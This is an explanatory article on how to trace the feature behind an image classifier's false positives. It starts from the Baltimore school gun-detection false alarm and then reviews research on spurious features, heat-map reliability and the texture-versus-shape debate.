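On 20 October 2025, a weapon-detection system set off an alert about Taki Allen, a 16-year-old holding a packet of crisps outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The system, made by Omnilert, searches images from school security cameras for guns. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained safety staff review each alert and either cancel it or validate it and notify the police.

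The alert went out at 7.04 pm. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* reports that Allen and three friends filed a complaint in November 2026, alleging that the alert had a confidence rating of 90% and that Omnilert's own monitoring team approved the image before forwarding it. No court has yet ruled on their allegations. In CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, Omnilert's spokesperson said that the image closely resembled a gun and that the company had verified it.

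By 7.06 pm, two school safety officials and a police officer assigned to school safety had reviewed the alert and cancelled it. The principal did not know this, according to The Baltimore Banner, and at 7.17 pm she reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The state's inspector general for education found that someone enlarging the image on a phone could miss the text message announcing the cancellation.

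Police arrived at 7.23 pm. The students allege that officers, many with guns drawn, ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. The officers found no weapon. The classifier and Omnilert's reviewers had both made a false positive, and the district's reviewers had corrected it, but this did not stop the police response.

The published error figures mostly concern precision. According to the Banner, the inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required a call to the police. In their lawsuit, as described in WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*, the students present this as a finding that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. These claims differ because an alert about a security guard's gun, for example, would be correct but might need no police response. Precision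 was probably still very low, and the classifier's own precision is even lower if Omnilert's team screens every alert before forwarding it.

A false-positive rate can't be calculated from these figures because they don't include the number of inputs without a gun. The students' lawyer claimed in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips* that the county has 12 false positives a day. The district says the system uses more than 7,000 cameras, so 12 a day would be one false alarm per camera about every 580 days. If we assume, only for illustration, that each camera supplied one image a second, the false-positive rate would be about 1 in 50 million images. Even with a rate that low, almost all of a classifier's alarms can be false if it examines that many images and very few contain guns.

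Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that it sends anything that could be a firearm for review because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. This is an argument for a low threshold, but judging it requires recall figures at different thresholds, and the public statements about the case include none. In January 2025, the same system failed to detect the handgun used in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville. Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* reports that Omnilert's chief executive said the gun was not visible to the cameras. If so, a lower threshold would not have helped, and a recall figure calculated only from images with a visible gun would exclude that failure.

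The inspector general also concluded that the system showed no bias in flagging Allen, who is Black. The reason given, according to the Banner, was that the software does not consider race or gender and looks only at a moving object. But a classifier that does not take race as an input can still make more errors for one group than another, for instance if it handles some combinations of skin tone and lighting badly. Testing for that would require comparing false-positive rates between groups.

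Nobody appears to have established which feature triggered the alert. The inspector general attributed it to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip, and said the system had not detected the packet itself as a threat. An Omnilert spokesperson blamed problems with the image, including the lighting on the packet. Allen, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Cops alerted by AI gun detection system arrest high school student*, remembered holding the packet with "two hands and one finger out".

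None of these accounts includes a test of the classifier. Omnilert could rerun the classifier on the same images with the packet edited out and the hand unchanged, then with the packet in place and the hand in a different position, and compare the scores. Even a clear result would not show whether the classifier had learned a false association in training or the object looked like a gun from that camera.

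## Finding the feature that sets off a false positive

To find out what set off an alert like the one at Kenwood High School, an investigator needs access to the classifier and a supply of test pictures. The search then has four steps:

1. Collect false positives of a single category, such as photographs without a hummingbird that the classifier labels "hummingbird".
2. Look for something they share that other photographs lack.
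3. Form a hypothesis that could turn out to be wrong, for example that a bird feeder is enough to produce the report.
4. Test it on new pictures that contain the feature but not the object, and on similar pictures that contain neither.

The first step includes checking the labels. Augustin and colleagues re-examined 137 alleged false positives from POPE, a benchmark for vision-language models. The object the model reported was in the image in 25.5% of cases, and another 22.6% were ambiguous.

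The last step needs new pictures because the old ones were chosen for being misclassified, so the classifier's errors on them can't identify the cause. Suppose it reports a hummingbird in 60 of 100 new photographs of feeders with no hummingbird, and in 2 of 100 photographs of similar gardens with neither a feeder nor a hummingbird. The feeder is then a harmful spurious feature. If the second number were 55, the garden would be the more likely cause.

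Deleting the birds from photographs of hummingbirds at feeders can mislead. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that a mask covering only the object preserves its outline, while a larger box hides much of the scene. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) removed the patches showing an object before three vision-language models processed the image. The models still reported the object in 15% to 50% of cases, far more often than in ordinary photographs without it, probably because the altered images were unlike anything in their training. They reported it more often when spurious cues were present, so comparing images with and without the cues was still informative, but the rates themselves were not realistic.

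Another option is to generate the pictures. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) tested ImageNet classifiers on generated images of a peafowl, with and without firemen beside it. Adding the firemen reduced the accuracy of AlexNet, an early network, from 100% to 4.6%, but reduced that of the much newer ConvNeXt-Small only to 92.9%. Testing a suspected texture also requires specially made pictures, because nobody can photograph a texture without an object.

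### Splitting a category's logit into components

Checking errors by eye is slow for 1,000 categories, and it can't start until the classifier has made errors. Neuhaus and colleagues developed class-wise neural PCA, which starts from a category's own training images instead. PCA, or principal component analysis, finds the directions in which a set of data points varies most.

In their classifier, a ResNet-50, each of the 2,048 neurons before the last layer contributes its activation multiplied by its weight towards "hummingbird" to the hummingbird logit. The researchers calculated all 2,048 contributions for every hummingbird training image, subtracted each neuron's average, and found the main directions of variation in what remained. Each direction v is a pattern over all the neurons, written as a vector of length 1. For an image x, component number l contributes

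α_l(x) = (sum of the entries of v_l) × (distance of x from the average, measured along v_l)

to the logit, and the components add up to the whole:

logit(x) = α_1(x) + α_2(x) + … + α_2048(x) + constant

The constant is the average logit of the hummingbird training images.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network has two neurons and that half of the hummingbird photographs include a feeder. The neurons contribute 2.6 and 2.8 to the logit when there is a feeder and 1.4 and 1.2 when there isn't, so each averages 2. The photographs vary along the direction (0.6, 0.8), whose entries add up to 1.4. A photograph with a feeder lies 1 unit above the average along this direction, which adds 1.4 to its logit. A photograph without one lies 1 unit below, which subtracts 1.4. The feeder therefore raises the logit by 2.8, with 1.2 coming from the first neuron and 1.6 from the second, so examining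 either neuron by itself would understate the effect.

The components describe variation, so the method will probably miss a feature that is equally strong in every training image of a category. That feature's contribution would be part of the constant.

### Turning components into pictures that people can judge

A person can't interpret a list of 2,048 numbers, so Neuhaus and colleagues made a picture of each component. They started with a plain grey image and adjusted its pixels to make α_l as large as possible, within a limit on the total change. They needed an adversarially robust classifier, one trained to withstand small changes designed to mislead it, because the procedure produces meaningless noise with an ordinary classifier.

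They did this for the 128 components that varied most in each category, then kept the ten whose pictures the classifier most confidently assigned to that category. A machine-learning researcher looked at each picture, the five training images with the highest α_l, and heat maps of the regions that activated the component. The researcher marked a component as spurious if the picture mainly showed something other than the object, the five training images consistently showed the same thing, and the heat maps lay mostly off the object.

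This took about 45 seconds per category, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. A second person checked the 337 marked components and removed any they disagreed with, which left 322 spurious features in 233 categories. The bird feeder, the second hummingbird component, was one of them.

Singla and Feizi had earlier inspected the five most important single neurons for each category and reported 630 spurious features in 357 categories. Their criteria were looser because they looked for any spurious feature, not only harmful ones. Single neurons also tend to duplicate one another, which leaves fewer places in the top five for other features. For "badger", three of the five neurons had exactly the same five top images. For "groom", four neurons responded to nearly identical scenes, yet the labellers called three of them spurious and one core. PCA components overlap less because their directions are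 at right angles.

Neuhaus and colleagues tested the features on real photographs by sorting the nine million images in OpenImages, a public collection, by α_l. They looked through the top 625 that the robust classifier assigned to the category, and kept those that lacked the object but that three ordinary classifiers also assigned to the category. This left 77 photographs for "hummingbird" and 179 for "freight car", where the spurious feature was graffiti. Many of the hummingbird photographs showed red flowers and no feeder. Hummingbird feeders have parts that imitate flowers, and the component's picture also had flower-like shapes, so "bird feeder" was too narrow a name for what the network had learned.

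A smaller check gives some idea of how often such features cause an error. The researchers gathered ten photographs each of empty feeders, canals without a gondola and US flags without a flagpole, and used no classifier to choose them. The robust classifier reported the absent object in six of the feeder photographs, eight of the canal photographs and seven of the flag photographs. Its ImageNet accuracy is only 57.4%, so better classifiers may make fewer such errors.

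*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) uses a different method, mapping how concepts depend on one another inside a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches. Its examples of ImageNet categories with spurious features are also freight cars and hummingbirds.

### Telling the two patterns of error apart

Once the feature is known, the investigator can check whether the false positives contain an object from another of the classifier's categories.

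If an image contains a feature associated with the reported object but not the object itself, the error is a spurious class extension. For example, classifiers label empty feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars, and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because the test images show objects from the listed categories, not walls or leaves alone.

If they do, the classifier is probably relying on a spurious feature that both categories share, as when classifiers label fountains as fireboats. These errors lower test accuracy for the mislabeled category, in this case fountains. Counting the jets of water in the training images of both categories would show whether jets were more common with fireboats.

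One feature can cause both errors. The bird feeder does, because its flower-like parts are also something that hummingbirds share with bees.

### Spurious ImageNet

Neuhaus and colleagues built a test set called Spurious ImageNet from 100 of their spurious features, each from a different category. For each category, it has 75 photographs that show the feature without the object. They included a photograph only if two people agreed that it showed the feature and not the object, and at least two of four classifiers still reported the object.

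The table gives selected 2023 results as the AUC (area under the curve), averaged over the 100 categories. The AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen photograph with the object a higher probability for the category than a randomly chosen one with only the spurious feature. A perfect classifier scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

| Classifier | Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
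|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.2% | 0.851 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 82.8% | 0.748 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k only | – | 0.943 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k only | – | 0.931 |
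| ViT-L (CLIP) | Captioned web images, then ImageNet | 88.2% | 0.912 |

Pre-training on more data clearly helped. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet in which flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus have their own categories. Its training pictures include feeders labelled "feeder", which lower the feeder's weight towards "hummingbird". Further training on ordinary ImageNet, which lacks these categories, usually undid part of the gain. The Swin Transformers were an exception, with Swin-B rising from 0.808 to 0.877.

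Architecture had no consistent effect. ResNet-101 is deeper and more accurate than ResNet-50 but scored much lower, and transformers such as ViT had no clear advantage over convolutional networks. Small differences between architectures may also be misleading, because a smaller ConvNeXt was one of the four classifiers used in selecting the photographs, which may have made the set harder for related models.

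A high AUC doesn't rule out frequent false positives, because it depends only on how the classifier ranks the photographs. If a classifier gave every real quill a probability of 0.99 and every page of handwriting 0.90, its AUC would be 1, but every page would still be a false positive. Similarly, the ConvNeXt-L that had both kinds of training had an AUC of 0.93 for "quill" but labelled more than 70% of the handwriting photographs as quills. The false-positive rate on the test photographs is therefore worth reporting next to the AUC.

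For "puck", the AUC was 0.69 and all 75 photographs were false positives. The puck in an ice hockey photograph is tiny or out of sight, so the classifier had learned to recognise the players and the rink instead of the puck.

### Vision transformers and vision-language models since 2025

Kang (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, removed patches of ImageNet photographs one at a time to see which ones the prediction depended on. In certain categories, predictions for many images depended heavily on something other than the object, such as a watermark or the background, and this was true across several models.

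Hosseini and colleagues tested vision-language models on the 100 categories of Spurious ImageNet and on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. For each category, GPT-4 proposed up to 32 cues, which were objects or backgrounds that often appear with the target. For each cue, an object detector ranked photographs without the target by how clearly the cue appeared. The researchers asked each model whether the target was present in the photographs at the top and bottom of each ranking, and kept the cue that made the biggest difference to the model's answers. For LLaVA and the target "bird", that cue was again a feeder.

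| Model | ImageNet, with cue | ImageNet, without | COCO, with cue | COCO, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 12.1% | 0.5% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 (2026) | 18.8% | 1.9% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.2 | 9.0% | 0.5% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 18.4% | 1.0% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.2% | 0.2% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

The percentages are false-positive rates, and they update the figures in *Seeing What's Not There*, an earlier version of the same paper. Hosseini and colleagues warn against using the rates to rank models. Each rate is for the worst of many cues, so a typical cue would cause fewer false positives. All five models are small or low-cost, so the rates may not apply to the most capable systems of 2026.

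This approach can find only cues that GPT-4 proposes. Augustin and colleagues found stranger ones by using the tested model's own answers to guide the search. They adjusted a generated image until the model answered "yes" to a question such as "Can you see a leopard in this image?" while an object detector found no leopard. They then looked for real photographs resembling the generated image, kept those that caused the same error, and searched for more like them to check that the error was systematic. Across the three models, this turned up about 607,000 images, compared with 340,000 from a search based on a language model's suggestions. One model reported leopards in photographs of beads, possibly because "leopard beads" exist, and another reported dams in pictures of cartoon frogs.

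A check of the images found for one of the models showed that 5.2% did contain the object, so the automatic search makes some labelling mistakes. Augustin and colleagues had people verify a smaller set of images that had caused false positives in two other models. On these images, GPT-4o-mini reported the absent object 23.3% of the time. PaliGemma 2 reported it 59.1% of the time, compared with only 2.7% on POPE.

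### What heat maps show and where they fail

A heat map colours each part of an image according to how much it appears to support a chosen category. The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how much the category's logit would change if each pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the image, and Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network to highlight broader regions. If the map for "hummingbird" highlights a feeder, the feeder is a likely cause of the false positive.

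Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how reliable such maps are when the right answer is known. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, and added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one category. They counted a classifier as relying on one of these signals if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of them to that category, and as normal if every signal switched fewer than 10%.

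They then scored how closely each heat map resembled an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For hand X-rays with the tag, four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on classifiers that relied on it, but the same methods also scored between 0.46 and 0.61 on normal classifiers, which ignored it. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient map was closer to the ideal on the normal classifier (0.76) than on the one that relied on the tag (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the classifier uses it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

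Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a classifier. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), the median rating for a classifier that relied on a spurious signal was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants knew which signals to look for. The only group to reject the classifier, with a median of 2, knew about the possible signals and used a different tool. Using that tool is more like testing a hypothesis, because the user names a concept and the tool measures how much a category depends on it.

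Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected to how this study scored the maps. One of its measures compares the maps that a normal and a faulty classifier produce for images *without* the signal. High similarity means that a user would notice nothing wrong. Cardozo and colleagues calculated this measure for maps designed to be ideal and for maps of pure noise, and got 0.991 and 0.996. Because the measure can barely separate these two extremes, it is of little use for judging the methods in between.

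For a better test, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal classifiers for each of three planted signals, using simple images of geometric shapes. They then trained another network to identify from a single heat map whether a faulty or normal classifier had produced it. On classifiers it had not seen before, this network was right 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise, compared with 50% for guessing. So the maps contain information about the fault, though often in a form that people can't see. But training such a detector takes dozens of classifiers already known to be faulty or normal, and an investigator usually has only one classifier and doesn't know whether it is faulty.

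An investigator who has collected false positives is still better placed than the participants in the user study. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the map on inputs that contain the suspected signal, for the category linked to it. If a visible feature caused the false positives, those images contain the signal, and the category to map is the one the classifier wrongly reported. The investigator can then use the highlighted region to form the hypothesis for the third step, and test it on pictures with and without the feature.

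Sometimes a false positive is caused by a feature that is missing from the image. In an experiment in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a classifier learned to rely on an artificial patch and then often labelled sheep without the patch as cows. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, since it cannot highlight a patch that isn't there. Tracing the prediction to the training images that most influenced it revealed the patch.

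Other researchers combine the heat maps of many images to find patterns that no single map would show. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes a technique that sorts heat maps into clusters and looks for unusual ones. It exposed a classifier that recognised horses by a photographer's watermark, although people still had to decide which clusters were spurious. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and applies statistical tests across the whole dataset. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) argues that pooling results across images in this way assumes the feature is in roughly the same place in each one. That assumption is reasonable for a hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray but not for a bird feeder, which can appear anywhere in a photo.

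*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) tests a method for classifiers that take an image and a text together. The method measures how much of each prediction comes from the image and how much from the text, then flags predictions that differ from the usual balance. In tests with planted signals, it caught every case in which the signal was in the image and 73.8% of those in which it was in the text, with no false alarms, but each test group had only 10 to 15 inputs. The method would also miss a spurious feature that had influenced most predictions since training, because that influence would be part of the usual balance.

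## Testing whether texture is to blame

If a classifier mistakes a picture of a ringed shell for a sea urchin, the cause could be the rings, the oval outline or the colour. Researchers have tried to isolate the effect of texture by combining it with a conflicting shape in the same picture, removing it, or showing it alone. These tests measure different things, and only some of the results help explain a particular false positive.

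### A cat with elephant skin

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) made the claim that image classifiers favour texture widely known. In the first tests, convolutional networks recognised far fewer silhouettes and line drawings of objects than people did, but this was hard to interpret because the networks had trained only on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues therefore made more natural-looking pictures in which the shape and the texture belonged to different categories.

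The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. An elephant texture was a close-up of skin, and a bottle texture showed many bottles side by side. All four of their networks classified all these pictures correctly. The researchers then combined the photographs and textures into 1,280 cue-conflict images using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. ResNet-50 classified one original photograph as "tabby cat" with 71% probability, and the same cat repainted with elephant skin as "Indian elephant" with 64% probability.

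The score for a set of such images is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Answers that match neither category don't count toward shape bias. If a classifier picks the shape's category for 200 images, the texture's for 600 and something else for the other 480, its shape bias is 200 out of 800, or 25%.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16).

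To find out whether the training images were responsible, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylised images had a shape bias of 81%, so the preference for texture depends on the training data and is not fixed by the network's design. They checked the stylised images with a network that uses only patches of 9 × 9 pixels. Its top five predictions included the right category for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs but only 10% of the stylised ones, so repainting had removed most of the useful local detail.

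The network trained only on stylised images was more accurate than the standard network under almost every kind of distortion except blur, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. Training on both sets and then on ordinary photographs alone raised accuracy on ordinary photographs to 76.7%.

### Preference and reliance

In ordinary photographs, an object's shape and texture usually indicate the same category. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that a forced choice between conflicting cues measures *preference* (which cue wins) and not *reliance* (how much the classifier needs each cue to recognise ordinary objects). A classifier might answer "elephant" because the elephant skin is the strongest signal in the picture, yet depend mostly on shape in other pictures.

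They also criticise how the test was built. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, and carries over colours and small shapes from the texture picture. The human participants answered by clicking icons that showed outlines, which may have biased them towards judging by shape.

To measure how much classifiers rely on shape, texture and colour, Burgert and colleagues suppressed one at a time in 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 everyday categories. They cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to destroy its overall shape, or used a 6 × 6 grid to also break up local shapes, such as the parts of an object. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to grey. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each classifier kept.

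| | Overall shape | Local shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| ViT (CLIP) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

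Losing local shape reduced accuracy by far the most, both for every network and for people. Modern training, with longer schedules and more varied image alterations, more than doubled the accuracy ResNet-50 kept without local shape. But EfficientNet still depended on local shape as much as the basic ResNet-50 did, so better training doesn't always help.

Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five collections of medical images and five of satellite images, and found that the features the classifiers relied on varied with the subject. Colour mattered most in the majority of the medical collections. The satellite classifiers depended more on texture than the others did, probably because fields and residential areas look like repeating patterns from above. Before any testing, texture is therefore a more plausible explanation for false positives in a classifier of satellite images than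 in one that recognises cars and cats.

The alterations were not equally strong, which weakens the comparison. Burgert and colleagues measured that the filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also adds straight edges where the pieces meet. As a control, they drew only those edges onto intact pictures. With an 8 × 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 0.54 on pictures with the added lines and 0.07 on shuffled ones. The lines alone lowered the score considerably, but they don't explain the whole drop from shuffling.

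### Replies in 2026

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, set out to correct for the unequal strength. A fall in accuracy depends both on how much the network relies on a feature and on how much useful information the alteration destroys. They estimate the second quantity with an index:

index = 1 − (separation of categories in altered pictures / separation in originals)

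Separation is the spread between the category averages divided by the spread within categories. Jiang and colleagues calculate it from handcrafted features, so it doesn't depend on the network under test. If the separation falls from 2 to 1.5, the index is 0.25.

They then compared Gaussian blur, which reduces texture, with warping, which disrupts shape, at strengths with similar index values. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy under blur, which suggests that they relied more on texture than on shape.

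This reverses the earlier study's ranking, but matching the strengths may not be the only reason. In a pilot test that used one fixed strength for each alteration, four of the five networks already did worse under blur, so replacing the shuffled grid with a smoother distortion may explain part of the reversal. Blur also weakens outlines. At that strength, two measures of shape fell to 79% and 57% of their original values, so the loss of shape could explain some of the lost accuracy. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not isolate shape and texture perfectly.

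Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) re-examined the original test in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* and found that people often can't tell what the textures in the cue-conflict images are meant to be. The agreement score for their 88 participants' answers was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

They also object to the ratio, because a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Damage to a network can therefore look like an improvement. When Kim and colleagues reduced the numerical precision of several ResNets, the networks became worse at recognising both shapes and textures, but their shape bias on cue-conflict images rose.

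Their replacement test shows shape and texture in separate pictures and measures how high the network ranks the correct category among all its categories. Texture made up 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. However, they chose ten of their 20 categories for distinctive shapes and ten for distinctive textures, so a result near one half may partly reflect that choice. Convolutional networks also ranked the correct category first for 63% of the texture pictures but only 46% of the shape pictures, so the results don't show that texture is unimportant for these networks.

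Other researchers still start from the original claim. *The Shape of Events* (2026) describes texture bias as widely reported. Anilkumar Girija and Hoemann (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, added a penalty on local texture during training and report that it cut ResNet-50's texture bias from 55.1% to 29.7%. Their baseline is far below the 77.9% that Geirhos and colleagues measured for the same architecture, so these percentages are hard to compare between studies.

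Part of the disagreement is over what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues count rows of bottles as a texture because the pattern repeats. In the suppression study, a single bottle in the row would be closer to a local shape, and the bilateral filter would preserve its edges. Researchers have not settled whether convolutional networks rely more on texture or on shape, and the answer so far depends on how they define and remove each one.

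### Textures tied to particular categories

An investigator does not need to settle that dispute, because a classifier may rely little on texture overall and still connect one texture to the wrong category. Suppose a network with 1,000 equally common categories uses dots only to recognise bibs. If removing the dots made it miss every bib, its average accuracy would fall by only 0.1 percentage points.

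Results for individual categories are more informative. Burgert and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 relied more on local shape than on texture in 88% of ImageNet categories, but not in the other 120 or so. It relied unusually little on local shape for categories such as zebras, spiders' webs and stone walls.

Hoak and McDaniel (2024), in *Explorations in Texture Learning*, looked for such connections directly. They gave ImageNet classifiers 5,640 pictures of 47 kinds of texture, such as woven, cracked and dotted, and counted which category the classifier reported for each kind. These are some of the most common reports:

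| Texture | Category reported most often | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycombed | Honeycomb | 73.1% | 75.3% |
| Cobwebbed | Spider's web | 65.5% | 69.1% |
| Striped | Zebra | 38.1% | 42.6% |
| Dotted | Bib | 24.8% | 41.5% |
| Polka-dotted | Bib | 24.7% | 34.0% |
| Scaly | Honeycomb | 13.5% | 9.4% |

Zebras and spiders' webs appear here too, although the two studies used quite different methods. The bib is more surprising, since dots are not part of what makes something a bib. Hoak and McDaniel easily found dotted bibs when they looked through some of the ImageNet training images. That fits a learned association between dots and bibs, but they didn't report how many bibs had dots, or whether dots were more common on bibs than on shower curtains, the next most frequent prediction for dotted textures.

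The classifier also had to choose one of its 1,000 categories for every picture, so it could choose a category on weak evidence, as with the urchin label for the lone shell under softmax. The 25% figure therefore does not measure how often the classifier would mistake a dotted mug for a bib, since that picture would also contain evidence for a mug.

### Textures in confident errors

In *Err on the Side of Texture*, Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) repeated the exercise with 362,880 synthetic pictures of 56 textures. ResNet-50 assigned more than 25,000 of them, or about 7%, to an object category with over 96% confidence. At least in those cases, the reported category scored far above all the others.

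They summarise the link between a texture and an object category in a Texture Association Value:

TAV = P(object | texture) × (1 − H_texture) × P(texture | object) × (1 − H_object)

P(object | texture) is the share of pictures of the texture that the classifier assigns to the object category. P(texture | object) is the share of all reports of that category that come from pictures of the texture. The two H terms are entropies, which measure how widely the reports for the texture or the object are spread. They must be scaled to between 0 and 1 for the formula to make sense.

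Suppose the classifier calls 25 of 100 dotted pictures bibs and also reports a bib for 25 pictures of other textures. The share of dotted pictures called bibs is 0.25, and the share of bib reports that are for dotted pictures is 0.5. Their product is 0.125 before the entropy terms reduce it. If the classifier had reported bibs for 225 pictures of other textures instead of 25, the second share would be 0.1 and the product 0.025. The formula therefore gives low values to catch-all categories such as "velvet", which was among ResNet-50's three most common reports for 19 of the 47 textures in the earlier study.

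Hoak and colleagues used these values to study ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 natural photographs that ImageNet classifiers confidently get wrong. Photographs of unrelated objects that ResNet-50 had mistaken for honeycombs had very similar textures. To test whether this pattern held across the collection, they assigned each photograph a texture and compared it with the most common texture in the photograph's true category. The two differed in over 90% of cases. In up to 60%, depending on the network, the assigned texture matched the category the network wrongly reported.

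They conclude that texture explains these errors, but their evidence is weaker than it looks because of how they identified the textures. They compared the classifier's probabilities for a photograph with its typical output for each texture, and chose the closest match. If a classifier mistakes a photograph for a honeycomb for any reason, its output resembles its output for honeycombed textures, so the method is likely to assign a honeycombed texture. The method itself therefore produces part of the mismatch between the assigned texture and the photograph's true category.

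In an independent check, ten graduate students chose which of four textures best fit ordinary ImageNet photographs. They agreed with the method 61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Agreement was over 90% for hairy and fluffy textures but only 13% for cobwebbed ones. The check did not cover the misclassified photographs in ImageNet-A, where the circularity problem is most serious. The association values are good for finding textures that may have caused errors, but they cannot establish what caused an individual error.

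### Testing one suspected texture

For a single suspected error, the most direct test is to change the texture of an object while keeping its outline, average colour and background the same. Suppose a classifier detects a bib in a photograph of a dotted cushion. The investigator can replace the dots with plain cloth, then with stripes, and compare the bib logit across the three versions. The dots contributed to the error if the logit falls sharply in both altered versions, but not if it stays the same.

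General-purpose image transformations are a poor substitute for this edit. A bilateral filter would probably leave large, high-contrast dots intact, and cutting the image into squares and shuffling them would still leave dots in the squares. Style transfer would spread dots over the background.

The investigator also needs to know whether the dots cause errors on other objects. This means preparing plain, striped and dotted versions of, say, 100 cushions, mugs and umbrellas, none of which is a bib. The following results are invented:

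| Bibs reported, plain | Striped | Dotted | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 30 | The classifier associates dots with bibs |
| 1 | 28 | 30 | Any bold pattern has this effect, or the editing does |
| 30 | 29 | 31 | Something other than the pattern, such as the objects' shape or setting |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | Dots are rarely enough for a report on these objects |

The last result would not completely rule out the dots. They may raise the bib logit on every object, but not above the logits for other categories, as the ringed texture did with the sea urchin logit. They would then cause an error only when something else also resembles a bib. If the bib logit is higher for the dotted versions than for the plain and striped ones, the dots are a contributing cause. If it is no higher, and removing the dots from the original cushion makes no difference either, the investigator should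 look for another feature.

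## Following a feature through weights shared with other features

Editing a picture can show that dots make a classifier report a bib, but not where the network stores that link. Häggström's diagram has a single connection for the link, which real networks rarely have. They use distributed representations, in which a feature is a pattern over many neurons and each neuron also helps represent other features.

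### Why no single weight holds the association

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the last layer reads only four neurons. One unit of dots raises each neuron's activation by 0.5, so the feature direction for dots is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The weights from these neurons to "bib" are (0.3, 0.2, −0.1, 0.2). The effective association between dots and "bib" is the amount that one unit of dots adds to the bib logit:

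0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (−0.1) + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.30

The first weight also happens to be 0.3, but it supplies only half of this total. The third weight weakens the association, although its neuron belongs to the pattern for dots as much as the others do.

Training spreads the association because the update rule changes each weight in proportion to its neuron's activation. A dotted bib activates all four neurons equally, so it raises all four weights by the same amount. Pictures with other features raise or lower the same weights in other combinations, so one of them can end up negative.

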